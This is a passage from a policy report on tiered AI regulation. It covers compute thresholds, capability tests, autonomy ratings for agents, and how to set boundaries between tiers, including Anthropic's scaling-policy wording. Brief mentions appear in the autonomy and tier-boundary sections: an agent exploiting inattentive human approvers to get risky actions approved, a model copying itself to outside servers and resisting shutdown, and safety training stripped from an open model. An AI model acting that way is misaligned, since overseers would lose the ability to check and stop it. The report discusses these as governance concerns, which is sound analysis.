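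At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months (log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years). To keep covering the same capability, a legislature would have to halve its threshold every four or five months. But the estimate is very uncertain, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after one year, starting from 10^26 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
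|---|---|---|
| None (low end of Ho and colleagues' range) | 10^26 | Never |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 9 times (alternative estimate, from the most efficient models of their time) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 13 months |
| 50 times (high end of the range) | 2 × 10^24 | 7 months |

The speed also depends on who is catching up. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post, estimates an improvement of about 60 times per year for developers reaching a capability that others already have. A critic there objects that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Even so, a regulator has to worry about this case, because a later, more efficient developer could match such a model while staying far below the compute threshold.

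This matters only if the capabilities that fall below the threshold are dangerous. If the sixfold rate held, a capability that took 10^25 operations when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 1.5 × 10^23 now. Many models of that strength are probably harmless enough to leave alone. But when the threshold is fixed, the models just below it keep getting more capable. On Ho and colleagues' scale, models trained with constant compute gain about 0.3 points a year, roughly half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

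### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as an initial filter, to pick out the general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. Its reasons are that some high-compute models pose little risk, some low-compute models pose a lot, and better algorithms weaken the link between compute and risk over time.

That defence still holds after Kaplan's disclosure, though a threshold of 10^26 looks too high for the purpose. Barnett (2025) notes that more compute still makes models more capable, as do better algorithms, and McCandlish also calls compute an important foundation of AI research. A compute threshold set well below the frontier can still exclude the great majority of AI systems with almost no effort.

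David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to a low threshold. He says that a draft bill written by Anthropic, which classifies models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is probably right about the direction over several years, since hardware gets cheaper and any threshold that keeps pace with improving algorithms has to fall. How much harm this does depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A startup can bear a short notification and a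 standard set of tests as the first consequence, but an annual audit would be harder to bear.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on another early measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for limits. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might bring its own safety problems.

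Loss may still give early warning that a compute figure is going out of date. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss had fallen about seven times faster at OpenAI since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Ho and colleagues' data end before that change, but capability measures have not sped up to match, according to Radar Digital, so it is unclear whether the sixfold estimate is now too low.

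### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the key steps in an attack, some of them with access to the model. Testers then measure how much the model improves their success.

The choice of task can change the result. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though novices made modest gains in intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The laboratory study therefore supports a lower tier than the computer-based study does. Laboratory tasks are closer to the actual harm but slow to test, and better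 models may be in use before the results arrive. A scheme therefore has to specify which tasks count towards classification, and it could reasonably use a worrying result on a computer-based task to trigger a laboratory trial.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a true scale, on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to draw a boundary at a certain index score. It matters less for a test of one dangerous task, where the regulator only needs to know whether the model helps too much. A single score, such as Ho and colleagues' index, can also understate the skill that makes a model dangerous. Claude models did better than that index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images.

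### Exemptions for cost, size and openness

In 2026, the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models, whose weights anyone can download, from its framework for voluntary review of cybersecurity risks, regardless of their capability. The framework would cover top models from US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported this in August in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy.

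There are reasons to exempt open models. They lagged behind the best closed models at the time, and many came from China, where a voluntary American review has little influence. Open weights also allow independent auditing and private use on a customer's own machines. But an exemption based on low capability would already cover the lagging models, and would end for any that caught up. Low price is no better a criterion than openness, because some frontier models cost less to train than outsiders assumed.

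Openness also makes a model harder to test properly. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from an open Llama 2 model for less than $200 of compute, so testing an open model with its safeguards on reveals little about what people can do with it. Developers also don't reliably keep dangerous models closed. In an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, 61.5 percent of the biological AI tools rated as potentially dangerous were fully open source, and a tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how easily people could get it.

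Exemptions for small companies have a better justification, which is the cost of compliance. California's legislators added a revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening startups, according to an earlier California Assembly analysis. But revenue is a poor measure of that burden, because a new company that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing would escape most of the law, however powerful its model. Money raised or spent on training would be a better test of who can pay. Cheaper procedures or public help with testing would be better still, because they would not change the model's tier.

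### A combination of measures

A workable scheme would use training compute to decide which models to examine and capability tests to decide their tier. A developer whose model crosses 10^25 operations would have to notify the regulator before training ends and run a standard set of tests. The regulator would review this threshold every year and could change it without new legislation. Because some dangerous models are small, a model below the threshold would also be examined if it was trained on hazardous biological data or if its benchmark results were close to those of models already in a high tier.

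Each deployment would then get its own rating based on its declared use, tools and users. This rating could raise the model's tier but not lower it. Before release, open models would go through the same tests with their safeguards removed. The developer's size would affect fees, deadlines and paperwork.

The first weak point is the supply of tests and testers. If methods for evaluating severe risks are still years away, as the Institute for Security and Technology expects, a low compute threshold will leave regulators with more models than they can examine properly. They would have to rely on quick benchmarks, which are a weaker measure of danger. Developers may also split up or relabel their training to stay below the threshold, and a small laboratory that trains an efficient model in secret may never notify anyone. Deployment ratings depend on somebody being responsible for each deployment,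 but when a model runs on a private computer, that person may be the one who intends to misuse it.

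## Rating autonomy separately from capability

Two systems built on the same model make the same kinds of mistakes, but they can differ greatly in how many take effect. Suppose a model handles 120 refund requests an hour and gets 1 percent of them wrong. If a clerk reviews each decision before any money goes out, the clerk can catch most errors. If the system pays the refunds itself, about one wrong payment goes out between hourly checks, or about ten if someone checks only once per eight-hour shift. A better model lowers the error rate, but the company using it decides how long errors can accumulate, so oversight has to depend on both the error rate and the time between checks.

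Some companies already rate what an AI system can do separately from what it is allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates AI agents (systems that plan and take actions to reach a goal) on both scales at the oil company ExxonMobil. One agent finds gaps in drilling data and starts jobs to repair them. It could do this unsupervised, but a bad repair job can corrupt other data, so a person monitors the agent and approves consequential actions. A second system answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It may only advise, because nobody can check its answers against an independent record or undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. Each system operates one level below its capability. The company can restrict the first system to advice, and later restore its permission to act, without reassessing its capability.

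The ExxonMobil scheme also caps permission at the level of capability, which doesn't suit simple software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision. It has little capability and a lot of autonomy, and is probably harmless.

Permission can also depend on the place and the task. In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose authorising one robot for one type of task at one site. A robot that delivers meals in a care home could earn more autonomy there, but helping residents move would always require live supervision, however well the robot did in tests.

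### The medical software matrix

*Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, sets out a way to categorize software by combining the stakes of a decision with the software's part in it. It covers software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a hardware device. The categories run from I, with the least potential impact on patients or public health, to IV, with the greatest.

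| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to preventing death, long-term disability or another serious decline. It is serious if mistakes can lead to unnecessary procedures or lasting harm, but there is usually time to notice a wrong recommendation. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and predictably and need only minor treatment. Software informs care if its output won't trigger action soon. It drives care if it guides the next test or treatment, which includes sorting patients by urgency. It treats or diagnoses if its output leads to immediate or near-term action.

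Suppose a clinic uses an AI to handle messages from patients with moderate asthma, a serious condition in this scheme. At first, the AI finds each patient's recent test results and medicines for the nurse who reads the message. This informs care, so the software is in Category I. The clinic then has it recommend which messages the nurse should answer first, which drives care and puts it in Category II. Finally, the clinic lets it change doses and send prescriptions itself. The software is now in Category III because it treats patients, although the model is the same.

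The last version could reach Category IV. IMDRF treats a serious condition as critical when lay users rely on the software without support from specialised professionals. That rule would probably apply if the AI gives patients their new doses with no clinician involved.

The matrix has no legal force of its own. IMDRF says it is not a regulatory classification, and FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* presents it as a "possible" framework. The matrix also measures autonomy only indirectly. Software that diagnoses strokes from brain scans is in Category IV even if a doctor reviews every result before treatment, because the columns describe how the output affects care, not who has to approve that output.

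IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the matrix by listing autonomy as a separate feature with four values. Non-autonomous software produces output for a user to consider. Supervised software acts without approval while a user watches and can stop it. Conditionally autonomous software acts alone only in some cases, for example by filing normal scans and sending abnormal ones to a clinician. Autonomous software acts without user intervention. IMDRF doesn't assign categories to these values, so each regulator must decide how much weight to give them.

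### Five levels, from operator to observer

Most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). These benchmarks measure how often an agent completes a task, but not whether it would ask anyone first. Feng and colleagues instead define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user, and they name each level after the user's role. Their example is one agent, with the same model and tools at every level, that helps someone research the economic effects of generative AI.

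| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Searches or summarises when the user asks | Plans and directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's views | Can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or needs approval for a consequential step | Approves or rejects |
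| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

The scale doesn't measure how much an agent can affect. A level 5 agent in a sealed simulation may be safer than a level 2 agent with access to a company's payroll. Feng and colleagues treat the range of available tools as a separate property, which they call agency. They also count other AI systems as users, so a level 4 agent may get all its approvals from another program. For oversight, only approvals by people should count.

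Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. Testers would first let the agent attempt tasks alone, then add approvals, then advice and closer help, until it reached a set success rate. The least help it needed to reach that rate would determine its level. This test still partly measures capability. An incompetent agent that never asks permission would fail alone and get a low autonomy rating, even though nobody is checking its mistakes.

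### Turning a level into a tier

Toh and Jain's MAIAM, which sorts AI systems into three tiers of access, rates autonomy from 0 to 4. A level 0 system only answers prompts. A level 1 system uses tools within a single turn if a person confirms, and a level 2 system carries out longer plans with human checkpoints. A level 3 system works for extended periods with authority to take outside actions. A level 4 system can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3, the strictest, even if its capability indicates Tier 2. Toh and Jain don't specify which tiers the lower levels indicate.

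*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives organisations a more detailed method for rating their own agents. It is unrelated to Eide and Holt's ARC. The method treats levels 1 and 2 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high. It also scores twelve features from 1 to 3, including the actions allowed, reversibility and the sensitivity of the data. A single score of 3, or autonomy level 5, puts the agent in the top tier. The formula also includes an average score, but this never changes the result, because an agent with only 1s averages 1 and a single 2 is already enough for the middle tier.

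In both schemes, the highest rating on any feature sets the tier, so high autonomy can raise it but low autonomy can't lower it. IMDRF's matrix does allow a lower rating, and software for critical patients falls from Category IV to Category II if it only informs care. The clinic's AI reads health records, and TrustX ARC gives regulated data a score of 3, so all three versions would land in the top tier. The scheme would not distinguish an AI that looks up test results from one that prescribes medicine.

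How much low autonomy should reduce oversight depends on the type of harm. A competent person who checks the output makes honest mistakes less likely to cause harm, so a lower tier is reasonable when mistakes are the main concern. Low autonomy offers little protection against misuse. A chatbot that explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen takes no action itself, but the person reading the answer could use it to cause harm. Low autonomy should therefore reduce the checks aimed at mistakes, but not the tier that a model's dangerous capabilities require.

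TrustX ARC also tends to place agents in the upper tiers. Liu and colleagues score seven typical agents, with four in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest. Even a tool that suggests the next line of code is above the lowest tier.

Liu and colleagues' scores are also open to dispute. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, but give these agents a 1 for actions allowed, which their scale reserves for read-only or advisory systems. Full authority to execute transactions should score 3, which would move the agents from the middle tier to the top. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and may vary between users.

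### Reading autonomy from code

Looking at how developers have configured an agent can reduce that subjectivity. For *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for agents, without running them. Three researchers rated each application as low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions allowed, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how often it consults a person, and whether people can see what it is doing. Some ratings come almost directly from settings. For example, one AutoGen setting determines whether an agent asks for input at every step, only about when to stop, or never.

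Eight of the ten applications got the highest rating for actions, usually because they could run code, which allows almost any action. Seven got the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, meaning that their agents never consult the user. All ten had at least some logs.

The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.67 for how agents interact and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.30 for actions, arguably the attribute that matters most. Developers can add their own tools, which makes it hard to see from the code what an agent can do. Kappa also tends to be low when most items fall into one category, as they did here, so the raters may have disagreed less than 0.30 suggests.

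Even the human involvement ratings are hard to interpret. In each of two applications, one sub-agent consulted a person but the sub-agents that did the work did not. One application got the lowest autonomy rating for human involvement and the other got the highest.

Code inspection takes few resources and avoids the danger of running an unfamiliar agent. But it requires access to the code, ten applications are a small sample, and some behaviour appears only in use. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary step but object that it misses how agents and users interact. Inspection would work well as a first screen, with records of actual use to confirm the rating.

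### Hard cases

A nurse who has to approve 120 urgency recommendations an hour has 30 seconds for each and may soon accept them all. The software then effectively decides the order of patients, although it is still described as making recommendations. Feng and colleagues worry that an agent with aims of its own could exploit such inattention to get risky actions approved. Settings can also weaken approval. Cihon and colleagues found that an AutoGen agent set to ask for input at every step may still continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply.

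An approval step should count only if there is evidence that it works. The clinic could plant wrong recommendations, with safeguards for patients, and record how many the nurse rejects. If the nurse catches only 2 out of 20, a regulator should rate the system as if nobody were approving its output. Eide and Holt's robots need a similar check. Before a robot is given more autonomy in a care home, it must complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than one intervention per 400 hours. A robot could meet that limit because it works well or because its supervisor has stopped watching.

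Long unattended runs are difficult to rate because fewer approvals don't always mean less supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, including with the company's coding agent. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often, and the longest runs exceeded 40 minutes. Time alone is also a poor measure, because an agent that controls a chemical plant could do permanent damage in one minute, while a coding agent may spend 40 minutes changing hundreds of files that its user can restore from saved versions.

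When agents start other agents, rating each one separately can miss what they do together. In ExxonMobil's data system, each sub-agent has a capability level of 3, but the whole system has a level of 4 because it can combine their work to pursue a larger goal. TrustX ARC gives a group of agents the highest tier found among its members, which would miss such an increase. Zheng and colleagues rate the system as a whole, which is the better approach. If an agent can create others without limit, as one AutoGen feature allows, raters should assume that it will.

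Users can also widen an agent's permissions, for example by switching on automatic approval. A rating based on the cautious default would be too low for the users who take the most risk. IMDRF sets a useful precedent by giving software intended for several medical conditions the category of the most serious one. A regulator could similarly rate an agent at the widest setting its users can reach. That would give developers little credit for safe defaults, even though Cihon and colleagues found that most of the applications kept AutoGen's defaults. The fairest exception is for settings that users can't change, such as those locked by an employer. An agent needs a new rating if its developer widens its permissions after release.

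### Facts that should decide the rating

An autonomy rating should reflect how much harm a system could do before a person noticed and stopped it. Developers can call an agent an "assistant" to avoid strict rules, so the rating should rest on facts that an inspector can check. The four most important are which actions the system can take, whether people can undo them, how long it runs between effective checks, and whether someone can stop it in time. The table applies these four to the clinic's AI.

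| Fact | Finds background | Recommends urgency | Decides treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions allowed | Reads records | Orders the nurse's inbox | Changes doses and sends prescriptions |
| Reversibility | Nothing to undo | The order is easy to change, but lost time is not recoverable | The clinic can cancel a prescription only until the patient takes the medicine |
| Time between checks | The nurse sees each result before using it | Until the nurse reaches the lowest-ranked message | Possibly until the next appointment |
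| Ability to stop | The nurse can ignore it | The nurse can return to order of arrival | Staff must stop the system and find the prescriptions it has already sent |

Permissions and settings show which actions are possible, and logs show how often people check. Only a drill can show whether the stop control works, including on any agents the system has started. The system must also stop safely. Eide and Holt's robots would have to secure whatever they are holding, announce the problem, move to a safe position, notify the person responsible and wait.

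The clinic could lower the rating of the second version without changing the model. If a nurse skimmed every message within an hour, however low the AI had ranked it, a wrong ranking could delay an urgent reply by an hour at most. For the third version, a pharmacist could review each prescription before the patient received it. That would be slower, and it would help only if the pharmacist had time to read each one.

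## Drawing the boundaries between tiers

Once a regulator can measure capability and autonomy, it has to decide how many tiers to have and where each one begins. The older schemes for medical devices and microbes have only three or four tiers each.

### How many tiers

More tiers let oversight follow risk more closely, but only as far as tests can tell systems apart. Suppose systems are spread evenly along a risk scale from 0 to 100, each system's ideal amount of oversight equals its score, and every system in a tier gets the amount that suits the tier's midpoint. The table shows the average gap between actual and ideal oversight, first with a perfect test and then with a test whose random error has a standard deviation of 8 points, so about two thirds of results fall within 8 points of the true score.

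| Number of tiers | Average gap, perfect test | Average gap, imperfect test | Systems in the wrong tier, imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 points | 25 points | None |
| 2 | 12.5 points | 13 points | 6% |
| 4 | 6 points | 8 points | 19% |
| 10 | 2.5 points | 6 points | 50% |

With the imperfect test, going from one tier to four cuts the average gap by two thirds. Adding six more tiers reduces the gap by only another 2 points and puts half of all systems in the wrong tier. Most of those systems would be only one narrow tier off, so the harm would be small, but their developers would have grounds for a dispute.

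The economics of tiering began with the question of when regulators should set lighter rules for small firms, which Brock and Evans (1985) studied in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a $500,000 audit takes 10% of revenue at a company that earns $5 million and 0.1% at one that earns $500 million. Lighter rules make sense if small firms also do little harm, which is often true of pollution but not reliably true of AI.

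Any boundary also creates a jump in cost. Suppose the lower tier costs a developer $1 million a year and the higher tier $5 million. An upgrade that earns $3 million a year but pushes the model just over the boundary would lose the developer $1 million a year. The developer will probably drop the upgrade or look for a way to stay below the boundary on paper. Dropping the upgrade is a good result if it is dangerous, but if it is harmless, customers lose a better product. A middle tier costing $3 million would halve the jump and make the upgrade worthwhile, but it would add a second boundary to define and police.

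A regulator can raise some requirements gradually, for example by asking for 50 more hours of testing as a system's score increases, but a laboratory either has an airlock or doesn't. Boundaries between tiers therefore belong where a new kind of safeguard becomes necessary, as at BSL-3, where the design of the building becomes part of the containment.

Boundaries should also depend on the type of danger, because a model can be advanced in biology and mediocre at hacking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets separate boundaries for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. In 2025, the company dropped its commitment to define each AI Safety Level before building models that reached the one below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." A regulator probably needs only two or three boundaries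 for each danger until tests improve.

### Risk estimates, scenarios and capability tests

In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss how to set tiers. Drawing on that meeting, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing boundaries on numerical estimates of a harm's likelihood and severity. Where nobody can make such estimates, it proposes using scenarios, and capability tests only where scenarios fail too.

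A quantitative tier limits how likely harm at each level of severity can be. In Caputo and colleagues' example, an 85 percent chance of fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable but not a 95 percent chance, and a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable but not a 5 percent chance. They suggest that the number of tiers and the cutoffs should depend on how much risk society will tolerate, which researchers could begin to study by surveying people or examining the risks they already accept.

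Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity suits this method. Organisations already report attacks, which gives analysts a baseline, and AI will probably break into weak systems before well-defended ones, so small harms should give warning of large ones. Biological weapons are less suitable because the first serious attack could be a catastrophe, with few smaller attacks from which to estimate its likelihood.

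The severity of losing control of an AI is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much, and damage to fundamental rights may be impossible to quantify. For both, risk managers would write representative scenarios. A model would belong in the top tier if a scenario came fully true, and in a lower tier if only part of it did. For example, the top tier might begin when a model copies itself to outside servers and resists shutdown, and a lower tier when it gets past the controls on a test but stays inside the company's network. Regulators would need to look for these signs in simulations, because once a scenario comes true in the real world, it is too late to classify the model. The scenarios would also leave out any outcome their writers did not think of.

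Capability tests come last because they leave out much of what determines risk, including who would misuse the model and whether its safeguards would stop them. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments supply information about attackers, since companies can't easily survey criminal groups.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that, for now, companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A risk threshold is the most risk that is acceptable, while a capability threshold limits what a model may be able to do before it needs further safeguards. The paper considers risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably.

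Suppose 200 criminal groups a year try to break into hospital networks and 1 percent succeed, for two successful attacks. If society will accept at most one more attack a year because of AI, a model can raise the success rate to no more than 1.5 percent. On a realistic hacking test, the boundary is then where people using the model succeed one and a half times as often as people without it. If the number of groups doubled, the same limit would allow a success rate of only 1.25 percent, so the regulator would have to lower the boundary.

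This division of labour is better for routine decisions. If every model needed a new risk estimate, its developer would have many assumptions to adjust, whereas two testers can run the same test and compare results. But the analysts should publish the risk estimate behind each boundary, so that others can see when it is out of date.

### Allowing for errors in the test

A boundary on a test score shouldn't sit at the score where danger begins, because tests are imperfect and the two mistakes they can cause aren't equally bad. Suppose that systems become dangerous at a true score of 60, that the test understates scores by 5 points on average, and that the remaining error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points. Suppose also that leaving a dangerous system in the lower tier is 20 times as bad as putting a safe one in the higher tier.

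The first step is to correct the known error. A system with a true score of 60 will score 55 on average, so a measured score of 55 means an even chance of danger if the regulator had no prior reason to expect one true score more than another (a flat prior). Under that assumption, the chance of danger at any measured score m is Φ((m − 55) / 8), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

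Suppose a system has probability p of being dangerous, and that wrongly putting a dangerous system in the lower tier is 20 times as bad as wrongly putting a safe one in the higher tier. If the second error counts as a loss of 1 unit, the expected loss is 20p for the lower tier and 1 − p for the higher tier. The higher tier is the better choice when 20p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 4.8 percent).

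The bell curve has 1/21 of its area more than 1.67 standard deviations below its mean, so the boundary belongs at 55 − 1.67 × 8, or about 42. With a cost ratio of 5, the same steps give a chance of 1/6, a point 0.97 standard deviations below 55, and a boundary of about 47.

| | Missing danger costs 20 times as much | Missing danger costs 5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger that justifies the higher tier | 1 in 21 | 1 in 6 |
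| Boundary on the measured score | 41.7 | 47.3 |
| Chance that a system with a true score of 60 lands in the lower tier | 5% | 17% |
| Chance that a safe system with a true score of 50 lands in the higher tier | 66% | 39% |

Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers of this kind, with larger ones where tests are less accurate and in higher tiers. The calculation supports both recommendations, since mistakes about the most dangerous systems do more harm. It also shows that the buffer burdens safe systems, because at the stricter boundary two thirds of those with a true score of 50 end up in the higher tier.

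Better tests would spare many of them. If the standard deviation fell from 8 to 4, the boundary could rise from 42 to 48 with no change in the cost ratio. Averaging four tests would halve the standard deviation if their errors were independent, but they often won't be, because testers who don't know how to bring out an ability will miss it every time.

The boundary also depends on the assumption of a flat prior. If true scores cluster around 30 with a standard deviation of 15, only about one system in 44 is dangerous, and the boundary rises to 48. If they cluster around 60, as they might among frontier models, the boundary falls to 40. A regulator that uses training compute to choose which models to test should therefore base its prior on the models it selects, not on AI systems in general.

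### Wording a boundary for automated research

Some boundaries are hard even to define. If AI systems could do most of the work of AI research, every other dangerous capability might arrive much sooner. Anthropic has had a boundary for this capability since October 2024. By February 2026, the company was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed one version of that boundary. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but said such decisions required more subjective assessments than it would like.

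Later that month, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under version 3.0, a model would cross the boundary if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Progress also depends on things like computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity may not double the pace of progress.

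The April revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* specified the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities. In its example of a normal year, compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold combined gain. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. The revision also added a second way for models to cross the boundary, by becoming able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

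Another problem with April's wording was that it compared the pace of progress only with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose the fastest sustained pace before AI began to help was 10 points a year on some capability index. Growth in compute then slows, so that progress without AI would be 5 points a year, but AI brings it back to 10. That is double the pace without AI, so the model could cross April's boundary even though progress is no faster than before.

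In July, Anthropic decided that such a case should not count, because the boundary is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. If slower growth elsewhere kept offsetting the help from AI, progress might continue at the same pace. The new version therefore requires progress to be twice as fast as both the expected pace without AI and the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. In the example, progress would have to reach 20 points a year. As before, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the acceleration. The trend must now seem likely to accelerate further, whereas the April version required only that it could.

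The July wording is clearer and easier to check because it compares progress with a recorded past pace rather than a guess at the pace without AI. But it makes the acceleration test harder to meet. If AI did most of a company's research while a chip shortage kept the overall pace steady, only the replacement test might apply. Anthropic's separate boundary for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings would cover some of the danger, including sabotage of its own research. An outside regulator would still struggle to apply the acceleration test because it depends on the company's internal records and forecasts.

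Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier boundaries that are easier to measure. One could be based on the share of a fixed set of research tasks that a model completes without help. This measure would be less informative about runaway progress, but two evaluators could get the same result.

The company's May 2026 revision of its boundary for novel chemical and biological weapons is a better example of how to word a boundary. The old version applied if a model could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one applies if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred or so leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because the new wording specifies the users, the expertise they lack and the baseline, testers can design a study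 around it, although a realistic one would be expensive.

### Defining catastrophe in deaths or dollars

Laws often define the worst outcomes by number. The US bills that CSIS compared set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, sets a similar threshold for blocking a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

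| Source | Harm that counts | How likely it must be |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable and material" risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill, for blocking a model | Almost the same figures | "Foreseeable and imminent" risk |
| Anthropic's own policy | Harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | No figure |
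| Anthropic's boundary for novel weapons | An event comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No figure |

Numerical thresholds give courts and companies something definite to apply, but they also put very different events in the same category. A cyberattack can do $1 billion in damage without injuring anyone, while a pandemic that killed 51 people would be tiny next to COVID-19. SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, so a chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 200 people one at a time would not meet its definition.

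Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) said the draft would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life. Any rule that allows some risk allows some chance of death, whether or not it gives a figure. The critics' stronger point is about who chooses the figure. Caputo and colleagues also want governments and public debate to settle how much risk is acceptable. In this case, Anthropic had copied its figures from a law that California's elected legislature passed.

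Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, agrees with critics that the figures are too high. He describes them as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. He thinks events such as the Hugging Face break-in have since changed that balance. An incident like that may cause far less than $1 billion in damage and still be a clear warning. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, told critics that the figures would not limit companies' liability or the government's other powers, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.

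Lower figures alone might change little, because the word "imminent" is at least as restrictive. In June, Anthropic (2026) had recommended California's wording, a "foreseeable and material" risk, as the general definition of catastrophic risk. A 5 percent chance of a pandemic within two years is surely material, but a court might not call it imminent. If a court required danger to be more likely than not, the boundary in the test-score example would be 55 instead of 42, as it would be if missing a dangerous system were no worse than a false alarm. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. The department also couldn't set standards for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

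A tiered law could set several thresholds, each combining an amount of harm with a likelihood. For example, a small chance of 50 deaths might be enough to require outside testing, while blocking a release would take a higher chance of 50 deaths or a small chance of many thousands. But CSIS notes that the EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which nobody can sensibly count in deaths or dollars. For those harms, the scenarios that Caputo and colleagues propose are a better basis for a boundary.

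## Attaching safeguards and scrutiny to each tier

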